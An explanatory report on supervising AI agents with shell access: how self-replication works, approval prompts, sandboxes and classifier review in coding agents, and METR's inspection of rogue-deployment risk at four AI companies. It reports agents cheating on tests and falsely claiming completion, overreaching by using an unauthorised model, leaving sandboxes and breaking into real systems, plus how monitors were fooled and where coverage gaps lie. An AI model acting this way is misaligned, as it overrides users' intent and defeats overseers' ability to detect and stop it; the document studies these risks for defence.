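# Supervising AI agents with shell access and governing AI systems that can copy themselves

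## What shell access allows and what an AI system needs to copy itself

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act on a task instead of only answering as a chatbot would. Many agents, especially those that write software, now have shell access, which is permission to run commands on a computer's operating system. With a shell, an agent can move files, start programs and connect to other machines. People grant this access because most technical work on computers consists of such steps. The access also creates a supervision problem, because an agent can use the same commands for unauthorised work.

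Self-replication, in which an AI system sets up a working copy of itself on another machine without human help, is the case that worries researchers most. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the testing organisation METR all treat it as a key ingredient of loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The copying itself is mostly ordinary computer administration.

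### The model, the harness and the shell

A model on its own turns text into more text. Its weights, the numbers produced by training, are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, does everything else. According to Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent*, it manages context, tools, prompts, state and control flow. The programmer Simon Willison describes a coding agent as a model, a system prompt (the standing instructions) and tools in a loop, and says this is most of what it takes to build one.

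*Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by the OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026), describes how the company's coding agent, Codex, handles a request. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, the standing instructions and a list of available tools, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request that the harness do something, such as list the files in a folder. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final answer. A single request can set off hundreds of tool calls, so a person who reads only the final answer may see very little of what happened.

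The tools in Bolin's example include a weather service and a shell. The weather tool can only return forecasts for American states. The shell tool takes a command, a working folder and a time limit. The command can start any installed program that the agent's account is allowed to run, so this one tool gives the agent access to most of the computer.

UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals* describes a single step in three stages: the model chooses what to do next, the harness checks the choice against its policy and passes it on, and the operating system runs it. Nothing changes on the disk until the harness acts, so a rule in the harness can stop a command before it runs, whatever the model requested.

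### The same commands, with and without permission

Suppose a developer asks an agent to put a test version of a website on a rented server. The agent reads the project's files, installs missing packages and starts a web server on the developer's own machine. The web server accepts connections through a numbered channel called a port, and the agent requests the page to see whether it loads. The agent then logs in to the rented machine with the developer's credentials, copies the project folder to it, starts the same program there, opens the port to outside visitors and checks the page again.

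None of this looks alarming, but the log would look much the same if the folder held a model's weights and the program were an inference server, which loads weights and answers requests to the model. It would still show a login, a large copy, a new process and an open port.

The essay *Personality self-replicators* describes an agent that copies itself with permission. Alice runs an agent on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, and tells it to install a copy of itself at a cloud company. While she sleeps, the agent uses her login to create a server, downloads the framework, copies over the text files that define its personality and starts the second instance. This replica is harmless because Alice asked for it and can delete it. If the agent ran the same commands without her instruction, the result would be a rogue deployment, which means agents running without the knowledge or permission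 of the people responsible for them.

Whether a command is authorised depends on the people and the agreement behind it, which the text of the command usually doesn't show. The agent can also be misinformed about what is authorised. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during security tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the model had been told in its prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access. A misunderstanding with an outside evaluation partner had left the test machines online, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. A filter that looked only at commands would have had trouble catching this, since the models had been assigned to attack practice targets. Blocking the machines' internet access would have prevented the break-ins.

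Some actions, such as collecting passwords from a stranger's server, are obviously suspicious. An agent that already has valid credentials does not need to take such actions.

### What a working copy needs

A stored weights file does nothing by itself, so *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts an AI system as self-replicating only if it deploys a complete, functional replica on other machines without human supervision. The replica must include the model weights, application code and runtime environment.

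In practice, a copy needs a model, either its own weights or access to a model that a company hosts. It needs a harness, without which it can only produce text, and instructions, without which it has no task to continue. It also needs hardware with enough memory and disk space, and a way into that hardware, whether by permission, with borrowed credentials or through a security flaw. *RepliBench*, a set of tests from Britain's AI Security Institute for these abilities, considers a longer period and adds two requirements: money or computing power to keep the copies running, and persistence, meaning that a copy holds on to its machine and stays out of human control.

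The Institute tests each ability separately. It concludes that a model that fails some of the component tasks probably cannot replicate on its own, but that passing them all does not show that a model can, because it might still fail to combine them.

AI systems differ most in whether they can get hold of their own weights. A model normally cannot read its own weights, as *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out, but an agent with console and file system access could copy the file that holds them and start a new instance. This requires the agent to be able to reach the file, which it often can when someone runs a downloaded model on their own server. With a hosted model, the harness runs on the customer's machine and exchanges text with the developer's servers, where the weights stay.

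### How large a copy is

The size of a weights file is the number of parameters (the individual numbers in the model) times the bytes each one takes up. At the common precision of 2 bytes, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 gigabytes. Engineers can round the numbers more coarsely, which lowers quality somewhat. At half a byte per parameter, the same model takes up 13.5 gigabytes.

A byte has eight bits, so 54 gigabytes are 432 gigabits, which a 1-gigabit-per-second line can transfer in 432 seconds. The table applies the same calculation to other cases.

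| What moves | Size | Time at 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| Text files that define an OpenClaw agent | about 50 kilobytes | under a thousandth of a second |
| 27 billion parameters at half a byte | 13.5 gigabytes | 1 minute 48 seconds |
| 27 billion parameters at 2 bytes | 54 gigabytes | 7 minutes 12 seconds |
| The 122-billion-parameter model in the experiments of Air and colleagues | about 119 gigabytes | about 16 minutes |
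| 500 billion parameters at 2 bytes | 1 terabyte | about 2 hours 13 minutes |

These figures are best cases that assume nothing else is using the connection. On a home connection that uploads at 10 megabits per second, the 54 gigabytes take twelve hours and the terabyte more than nine days. Between servers, however, bandwidth is a weak barrier for all but the largest models. Air and colleagues report that one round of replication took their agents 30 to 60 minutes. Some of the agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, instead of copying them from the first machine. Limiting what that machine can send out would not prevent this.

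Hardware is the tighter constraint. To run at a useful speed, a model has to fit into the memory of graphics processors (GPUs). The 122-billion-parameter model occupied two data-centre GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and a 27-billion-parameter model needed one. Few servers on the open internet have such GPUs, and Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding suitable machines that are also vulnerable. They expect this to become easier as capable models shrink and GPUs become more common.

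Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* argues that the worm's network traffic would be very easy to detect, because it would include multi-gigabyte payloads and constant exchange between small devices that share one model. Air and colleagues are less confident, because large model transfers and new inference servers are routine wherever people work on machine learning. Both can be right, since a 50-gigabyte transfer would be unusual for a television box but normal in a research cluster.

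### Four situations, and who could stop each

In public discussion, people tend to describe several different events as an AI escaping. These events differ in what has moved and who still controls it.

The most contained case is an unauthorised agent inside its developer's own systems. It might start extra copies on the company's machines and use the company's model servers without moving the weights elsewhere. The developer controls the accounts, the hardware and the model, so it can stop the agent without outside help if somebody notices, which is not guaranteed. Wiblin (2026) describes how a METR tester inside Anthropic found overly broad permissions and cloud jobs that monitoring did not cover, but judged that spring's models too clumsy at key steps to do meaningful damage.

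The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access, so an agent on a customer's laptop has no path to them. When Air and colleagues tested closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, the models could not transfer their own weights and instead installed copies of Qwen, an openly available Chinese model. A leak of a closed model's weights would have to start inside the developer's infrastructure or with a theft. The developer can prevent a leak with encryption and limits on outgoing traffic, but once the weights have left its systems, whoever operates the machines running the copy decides whether to stop it. The largest models need a lot of specialised hardware, which narrows the search for a copy to places that have it. Air and colleagues warn that this barrier could fall, for instance if a system trained a smaller model to imitate the large one.

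Anyone may download and run the weights of an open-weight model, so a program that uses one can copy itself without stealing them. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a study from Anthropic, describes a program that carries the weights with it as it spreads or downloads them again from a public site onto each new machine. Nobody, including the model's developer, could shut down such a program from one central point. A public site could remove the file, which would close the download route but would not affect existing copies. Stopping those would be up to the owners of the individual machines, cloud companies and network operators, and the program keeps spreading as long as one working copy can reach a new machine.

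Finally, an agent can copy only its instructions and files and go on calling a hosted model. *Personality self-replicators* puts the defining files of an OpenClaw agent at about 50 kilobytes, so their size is no obstacle to copying. The agent can still be stopped because it depends on other companies. The company that hosts the model can refuse its calls, the cloud company can delete its server, and payment services can cut off its money. But they first have to identify the agent, which by default looks like any other small web application that calls a language model. A block by one model provider may also not be enough, because the agent may be able to switch to another. Bolin notes that in Codex, for example, the user can change the address of the model service. In a comment under *Personality self-replicators*, its author expects early cases to rely on the leading commercial models and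 later ones to run their own open models. The later agents would then be open-weight replicators, with no model provider that could refuse their calls.

According to the essay, this kind of copying is less dangerous than the spread of weights and likely to arrive sooner. The technical part of that forecast is persuasive, since current agents can rent a server and copy a few text files. The forecast is weaker on whether agents can fund themselves because, by the essay's own account, many of their attempts to earn money fail, and it is hard to separate fact from hype in claims of success.

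### Capability and propensity

Capability is whether a system can copy itself when told to, and propensity is whether it tends to do so unprompted. They call for different evidence, but test results often mix them, so a low score may reflect unwillingness rather than inability. In one series of 124 runs, Air and colleagues saw a Qwen model refuse the task 77 times. Because they wanted to measure capability, they excluded the refusals, which made the success rate 19% (nine of 47 runs). Across all 124 runs, the rate was 7%. The AI Security Institute found a subtler form of the problem: some models claimed to have finished tasks on which they had taken no action, and others noticed that they were in a simulation and then refused.

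An agent's own propensity to copy itself hardly matters when a criminal deliberately releases it, because the person supplies the intention and can remove an open-weight model's refusals by further training. It matters a great deal for an agent that acts on its own initiative, and the evidence about such agents has shifted. When the Institute presented *RepliBench*, it suggested that models in the wild might be held back more by a lack of ability than by a lack of motive. Air and colleagues cite the Institute's later findings, in which measured capability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025 without a single spontaneous attempt. Other researchers have provoked attempts under special conditions, such as telling a model that it was about to be replaced, so the lack of spontaneous attempts is established only for the situations researchers have tested.

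Supervisors cannot count on a model's good disposition, then, and they put several layers of control around it:

- Permissions settle which commands an agent may run and which ones need a person's approval.
- A sandbox restricts the files, programs and networks that the agent can reach.
- Egress control limits the outside addresses that a machine may contact.
- Monitoring means that a person, a program or a second model reads the agent's actions or reasoning, sometimes long afterwards: Anthropic (2026) found its models' intrusions by searching stored transcripts, the records of what an agent was told, thought and did.
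- Shutdown ends the agent's processes or cuts off its model, and only someone who controls the machine or the model service can do it.

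## Approval prompts and sandboxes in coding agents

Codex and Anthropic's equivalent, Claude Code, combine several of these controls on a developer's own computer. Some determine whether a command may run, and others limit what it can access while it runs.

In the earlier example, a developer wants her website on a rented server, and her agent asks to copy the project folder to an outside host and start a server there. The request could be what she wants, a misunderstanding or the start of an unauthorised copy, and each safeguard has different information for telling which.

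### Prompts and command lists

The oldest safeguard is the approval prompt, in which the harness shows the user a proposed action and waits for a yes or no before carrying it out. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's Manual mode asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Codex asks less often. By default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it edits files and runs commands inside the working folder without asking, and needs approval only to edit files elsewhere or use the network.

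In the example, the developer sees a command with a folder name and a host address, and she can refuse it. The prompt doesn't list the folder's files or identify the host's owner, so she has to know these things already or check.

Command lists reduce the number of approval prompts the user sees. Each rule marks a type of command as allowed, forbidden or in need of approval, and the harness checks every command against the rules. In OpenAI's (2026) description of how its own staff run Codex, one rule lets the agent view proposed code changes without asking, while others block specific dangerous commands or require approval for them.

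A list always gives the same result for the same command, but it checks only the command's text. If the developer has allowed the program that copies files, the rule will approve the copy regardless of the host. Rules that allow interpreters such as Python are broader still, because an interpreter can carry out almost any instruction. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own rule allowing shell commands. Five per cent allowed any command, and another 43% had interpreter rules that allowed nearly as much.

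### The sandbox and the proxy

A sandbox takes effect when the command runs. The operating system restricts the process, and every program it starts, to certain files and connections. Codex turns its sandbox on by default, blocking network access and limiting writes to the working folder. Claude Code's sandbox has similar limits but is off until the user or an administrator enables it. It covers only shell commands, so the permission rules still govern the agent's built-in file tools.

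Reading is less restricted than writing. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* warns that by default a sandboxed command can read files that hold passwords and cloud keys, unless the user adds them to a list of forbidden paths. It also explains that a sandbox has an advantage over an approval prompt because the boundary holds "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests".

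In the example, the copying program starts, reads the folder and fails when it tries to open a connection. The operating system has no information about the connection's purpose, so it blocks legitimate deployments as well as leaks. The agent can then ask to run the command outside the sandbox, which returns the decision to the user or to whatever reviews requests in her place. Administrators can disable this option.

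Both products can open the network selectively by sending traffic through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination against a list of permitted addresses. In Codex, the list starts empty, and a rule that forbids an address overrides one that allows it. OpenAI's internal policy allows expected addresses, blocks a public text-sharing site and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can name the hosts that a command needs, and approval opens those hosts for that command only.

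The proxy can therefore block the copy based on its destination but not its contents, because Claude Code's built-in proxy checks the host name and doesn't decrypt the traffic. Once the developer has permitted the host, the proxy can't distinguish a folder of web pages from a folder of model weights.

A permitted address may also allow more than the user intended. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes how files left Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office work, through the address of Anthropic's own service. That address had to be on the list of permitted addresses because the product can't work without it. Anthropic now treats each entry on such a list as permission to use every function available at that address.

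None of this limits the second half of the agent's request, because the local sandbox confines only processes on the developer's computer. The new server would run on the outside host, under that host's rules.

Stronger isolation can also make supervision harder. Cowork runs the agent's code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and corporate security teams found that their monitoring software couldn't track what happened inside it. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards, which it concedes is not the same as live monitoring.

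### Credentials and agent identity

The agent also needs a key or password for the outside host. If it uses the developer's own credential, it can do whatever she can do there for as long as that credential works. A short-lived credential with narrow permissions limits what the agent can do and for how long.

Cowork keeps the user's credentials outside the virtual machine and gives the machine a single-session token with reduced rights. Anthropic can revoke this token without affecting the user's own access. After the incident with the permitted address, Anthropic added a proxy that passes requests to its service only if they carry the token. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for code repositories: the sandbox holds a limited credential, and a proxy checks each request before attaching the real one. The cloud version of Codex makes secrets available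 while it installs the software a project needs, then removes them before the agent starts work.

For the website, a suitable token would permit uploads to one server and expire that evening. The host could then refuse a request to start some other program, but it still couldn't check whether the upload was a good idea. If the agent had used the developer's key, the host's log would show only her name.

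This is why security engineers discuss agent identity. Anthropic asks whether an agent should have its own identity or act as an extension of the user and inherit the user's permissions, and expects a blend of the two. With a separate identity, the owner of the outside host could give the agent fewer permissions than the developer has and could later see which of them had logged in.

NIST, the American standards agency, has a project on AI agent identity and authorisation. Six government agencies, led by Australia's cyber security centre and including its American and British counterparts, have issued guidance on adopting agentic AI. Anthropic refers readers to both, and to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. It still lists common identity standards as one of the things the industry needs to invest in.

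### Approval by a second model

Both companies now offer a second model that answers approval requests in place of the user. Anthropic made its version, auto mode, the default on its individual and team plans in August 2026 and has since extended it to interactive terminal sessions on every plan. OpenAI released its version, Auto-review for Codex, as an option in April 2026.

In Claude Code's auto mode, the harness first applies the user's rules, except those broad enough to allow arbitrary commands. It then allows most read-only actions and edits within the project. Nearly everything else goes to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block the action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier's two stages, a fast filter that leans towards blocking and a slower check that reasons about whatever the filter flags.

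The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. The harness removes the agent's explanations so the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve a command. It also removes the results of earlier commands, because a file or web page might contain text meant to manipulate the classifier. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, an interactive session returns to ordinary approval prompts.

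In Codex, a separate agent reviews only requests to go beyond the sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, the coding agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a user can respond to a refusal by approving one retry of that exact action, but the reviewer examines the retry and may refuse it again.

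When the agent in the example asks to copy the folder, Claude Code's classifier can check whether the developer mentioned the host. By default it trusts the working folder and the code repositories already connected to that folder, and treats other machines as external. A vague instruction to get the site online wouldn't clear a block, because an approval has to name the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. But the classifier doesn't receive the contents of files that the agent has read, so it may not detect that the folder includes customer records. It also can't confirm that an address the developer typed belongs to her.

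### Switching approval off

Users can also turn off approval prompts. Claude Code's bypassPermissions mode runs commands immediately, with a few exceptions, such as commands that the user's own rules forbid. Codex has one setting that removes both the sandbox and the prompts, and another that removes only the prompts.

Without an approval prompt or a sandbox, the copy begins before anyone reviews the request, and the remaining obstacle is the login at the outside host. A log may later show what happened. Anthropic tells users to confine its bypass mode to isolated environments without internet access, and OpenAI labels its full-access setting "not recommended". Even so, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode.

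### How often people and models get it wrong

Every figure below comes from the company that sells the product. "Overreaching" describes an action that goes further than the user authorised.

| Measure | Result | Test set | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that Claude Code users approve | 93%, later 97% | Anthropic's usage data | Spring 2026; August 2026 |
| Fall in prompts with Claude Code's sandbox | 84% | Anthropic's internal use | October 2025 |
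| Dangerous commands that people approved | 86.4% | 1,053 paid testers, one command each | August 2026 |
| Dangerous commands that auto mode let through | 11% | The same 1,053 cases | August 2026 |
| Overreaching actions that auto mode let through | 17% | 52 real actions from employees' sessions | Spring 2026 |
| Attempts to send data out that auto mode let through | 5.7% | 1,000 synthetic attempts | Spring 2026 |
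| Harmless actions that auto mode blocked | 0.4% | 10,000 internal tool calls | Spring 2026 |
| Overreaching actions that Auto-review let through | 9.7% | OpenAI's synthetic cases | April 2026 |
| User-approved requests that Auto-review refused | 0.9% | Sample of OpenAI's internal sessions | March 2026 |

The approval rates alone don't show that people have stopped reading, because most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve nearly all of them too. The experiment with paid testers is much better evidence. During a coding session, the organisers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 of the 1,053 testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were working in a prepared environment with nothing of their own at stake, so developers may do better on their own machines,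 but they would have to do much better to match the classifier.

Auto mode did worse on the 52 real actions, probably because these were subtler than a planted command. The sample is also small, so the 95% confidence interval around the 17% is wide, from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For instance, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

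OpenAI's 0.9% figure comes from comparing the reviewer's decisions with users' decisions. If users approve without reading, some of the reviewer's refusals may have been correct.

Evidence from actual use is consistent with the experiment but weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users had also chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

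Anthropic also commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to measure resistance to prompt injection, in which text planted in a web page or file redirects the agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But the success rate against the latest Claude models was only 0.09% even with approvals switched off, so the classifier accounts for little of their resistance.

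### Least privilege and broad access

Under least privilege, a long-standing rule in computer security, a program should have only the access its task requires. Applied strictly to a coding agent, this means a closed network, few writable folders and a prompt for every exception. Trębacz and colleagues argue that so much friction makes people less safe, because frustrated users switch to full access, write rules that are too broad, or approve commands they don't understand. Anthropic's data support this argument, since 62% of Claude Code users have either used bypass mode or told the program to stop asking about shell commands.

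Broad access also gets more work done, but it is hard to establish how much more. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its business plans submit about 25% more code changes. These users adopted the mode early and may already have been more productive.

The argument for hard boundaries begins with the fallibility of any judge, human or model. *How we contain Claude across products* adds that the potential damage grows as agents gain access, even while failures become rarer. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a harmful instruction hidden among ordinary ones. In 25 repetitions, the agent sent secret credentials to an outside address 24 times. Because the instruction came from the user, a check on the user's intent would not have caught it. Blocking the outgoing connection or keeping the credentials out of the agent's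 reach would have prevented the loss.

Anthropic calls its sandbox "high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring, and it has seen Claude models leave a sandbox to finish a task. Some jobs also require an opening in the sandbox. The website can't go online unless the agent can reach the rented server and log in. The safest opening lets one command reach one host, using a token that soon expires. People will rarely set that up by hand each time, which is the best argument for software that automatically proposes and reviews such exceptions to an otherwise closed sandbox.

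For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions. Asking for approval less often may help, but even early in a session the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands. People seem to engage more with plans. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. They presumably reject many of those plans over design rather than safety. Still, a developer can judge a plan to put her website on a particular server more easily than the hundred commands that carry it out.

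## METR's inspection of four AI companies for unauthorised agents

AI companies also use agents for their own work, often running on models they have not released. These agents work much closer to the model weights than a customer's agent does, and have access to a lot of computing power. METR examined what they could get away with at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published on 19 May 2026, covers the period from 16 February to 16 March.

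METR wanted to know whether internal agents could start a rogue deployment, which it defines as "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". This includes extra agents that run only on the company's own machines.

### Access and terms

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text a model writes as it works through a problem). The companies also shared unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR also used its own tests and public documents such as system cards, the reports developers publish with new models.

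The inspection also drew on the work of David Rein, a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile model. An Anthropic employee had started that project separately. No outsider had yet tested the other three companies' monitoring in this way, so METR relied much more on what those companies told it.

METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its unpublished facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies received in draft a week before publication but had no right to approve. METR considers this an improvement on earlier arrangements.

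The terms still favoured the companies. Any participant could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information, so readers cannot tell whether another company did. METR noted redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. One reader commented under the summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. According to METR's *Featured Research*, the organisation accepts no payment for this work, but companies have given it model access and usage credits. It therefore depends on them more for access than for money.

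METR stands by its conclusions despite these limits. It says that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies withheld nothing else important to those conclusions.

### Means: strong engineers, poor conspirators

METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions an agent can carry out. METR measured them with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight.

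The agents did best where they could easily check their progress. On MirrorCode, a benchmark from METR and the research group Epoch, an agent must recreate a complex program in another programming language without seeing the original code. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says agents can complete such tasks even when a person would need weeks. The agents were significantly weaker at tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or a sense of what an opponent would do.

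80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) explains the difference in terms of hill-climbing, making many small attempts and learning from quick feedback. An agent can improve a slow program this way, but it can't safely practise hiding from an investigator, because the first failed attempt may expose it.

Rein tested this more directly. He compiled 32 strategies for defeating Anthropic's monitoring, half of them effective, and the company's best internal models scored near chance at telling which were which. With so few items, a model that scored exactly half could have a true accuracy between about a third and two thirds. Even so, the result suggests that the models had little ability to judge which strategies would work, and inventing a good strategy is usually harder than recognising one.

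The agents also did badly at supporting themselves. In a test that 80,000 Hours describes, Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in any of four runs. An agent inside a company could use the company's machines for free, but one that had to rent its own would struggle to pay for them.

### Motive: cheating to finish a task

METR uses "motive" to mean whether agents might attempt harmful actions at all. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The incidents came from system cards, private company reports and METR's own tests.

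METR rated the incidents on two scales. Overreach measures how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user wanted, and deceptiveness measures what it did to avoid detection. According to BestHub's *Can AI Go Rogue?*, a secondary account, 25 incidents involved both, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a careful human reviewer.

Much of the evidence concerns cheating on tests. METR, as quoted by 80,000 Hours, says that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks, often in elaborate ways that it believes people would not consider. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one programming task once METR had made it hard enough. 80,000 Hours also cites an OpenAI test in which GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for its predecessor.

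One case shows how cheating could lead to a rogue deployment. Opus 4.6 had instructions to use GPT-3.5, an older model, through an account that turned out to have no credit. It recognised that the task called for GPT-3.5 but noted that the scoring program checked only the final output. It then searched online for someone offering a free model and used that instead.

Developers usually give agents a limited amount of computing power, and an agent with more of it is more likely to finish a hard task. 80,000 Hours considers this the main reason a model in 2026 might start a rogue deployment. On this explanation, training that rewards apparent success is enough to motivate the model, even if it has no desire for survival or independence.

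METR concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overreached, but outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. It put little weight on staged demonstrations of misalignment, such as those in which a model faces deletion, so its case for motive doesn't depend on them.

### Opportunity: what the monitors covered

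Opportunity is whether an attempt would succeed given the company's safeguards. Agents commonly have the permissions of the employee who starts them, including permission to run cloud jobs, so they can often obtain as much computing power as that employee could.

According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic and OpenAI require two people to approve access to model weights. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, but in May 2026 it was unclear whether the rule was in force, and 80,000 Hours knew of no such protection at Meta. At Anthropic and OpenAI, at least, an agent with one employee's permissions could therefore start extra copies of itself on company servers far more easily than it could copy the weights to outside servers.

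METR's most encouraging finding was that the most advanced models had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, because their design doesn't allow long chains of step-by-step thought otherwise. A monitor that reads this text has a good chance of seeing what an agent intends. The companies said they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible, which might have made it a less accurate record.

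The companies' monitors had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality, and an agent could disable or fool them. Rein did so at Anthropic with modest effort, although the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also read his notes and brainstorming.

METR's executive summary gives no figures for how much agent activity the monitors covered at any of the four companies. BestHub says OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of its agent traffic escaped automated monitors, and that Anthropic's monitoring caught over 80% of misbehaviour in artificial scenarios. Both figures are second-hand. OpenAI's appears to measure how much traffic the monitors cover, not how often they detect misbehaviour in it. Anthropic's is a detection rate for staged misbehaviour and does not show how much real traffic goes unmonitored.

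A later inspection casts doubt on the OpenAI figure. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports an estimate by outside researchers that, by 21 July, only about 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5 was eligible for monitoring. The two figures may rest on different definitions or periods, but the later one deserves more weight because the researchers had access to OpenAI's internal code and documents.

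For Google and Meta, METR's summaries offer only the general finding that monitoring varied in quality.

A gap in coverage is worse than a monitor that sometimes misses. Suppose a monitor has an 80% chance of catching each suspicious action, independently of the others. An agent that needs to take five such actions has about a 0.03% chance of going unnoticed. If the same agent works outside the monitor's coverage, the monitor will catch none of its actions, however many it takes. Someone would have to notice them in other records, such as cloud logs or bills.

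### What METR concluded

METR believes that internal agents "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity to start small rogue deployments" but "did not have the means to make them highly robust". By "small", it means on the scale that Rein found possible at Anthropic, where an unwatched deployment could have had enough computing power to run roughly one copy of a frontier model.

The second statement, on robustness, is that the agents could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active company investigation or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. To do either, they would have had to keep transcripts, cloud records and credentials consistent with one another for weeks, and the evidence on means suggests that they would have made mistakes.

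This is reassuring only if the company investigates, which it does only after somebody notices something. METR's upper bound doesn't rule out a small deployment that attracts no attention. Rein estimated that Anthropic would catch a deeply misaligned Claude within days, or at most weeks, because the model would have to take many actions to achieve anything meaningful. Before it was caught, the model might insert weaknesses that made later sabotage easier, though the company could find and reverse most of them afterwards.

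Some coverage overstated the conclusion. 80,000 Hours left the word "plausibly" out of its summary, and Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026) told readers to expect rogue AI to become the norm. METR's conclusion concerns what agents could have done in early 2026, though METR also warned that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months.

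### From cheating to a real rogue deployment

The 44 incidents show that such behaviour occurs, but not how often. They include only cases that somebody detected and then published or passed to METR, so they omit any that were successfully concealed. The high rates of cheating, by contrast, are biased upward because they come from tasks that were very hard or impossible. Companies' system cards report much less cheating.

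Running hidden agents also goes considerably further than faking a test result. Most of the cheating ended with the task, while a rogue deployment would have to continue unsupervised. The agent that borrowed a free model came closer, since it obtained a resource that nobody had authorised, but it used the model only to finish its assignment.

Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the American government's main AI agency, argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He says that the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, differing mainly in that the agents did not treat people as obstacles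 to overcome and had no ambition to take over. Those are large differences, and METR's evidence on motive doesn't show either attitude in AI agents.

The vocabulary may encourage people to skip the step. In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, Moody (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues. He is criticising press coverage, and his objection doesn't undermine METR's definition of a rogue deployment, which depends only on whether humans know about the deployment and have permitted it. The objection applies more to "motive", since readers may take it to mean a lasting goal when the evidence mostly shows behaviour under pressure to complete a task.

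A monitor's high catch rate in staged scenarios carries over to real misbehaviour only if the real cases resemble the staged ones. Companies also mostly use copies or other versions of their own models as monitors, and these could in principle cover for one another. A company can test for this by planting examples of known misbehaviour and checking whether the monitor reports them. According to 80,000 Hours, companies were not yet doing so at scale, because most did not consider such collusion a current problem.

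The incidents of summer 2026 tested METR's reasoning outside staged settings and confirmed that agents would take serious unauthorised actions to do well on a test. They also suggest that detection can be slower than Rein expected. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that detection took at least several days in every case, and weeks or months in some. But all these incidents happened during tests of hacking ability, so they are weaker evidence about an agent whose regular work is fixing a company's software.

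### Responses and calls for more access

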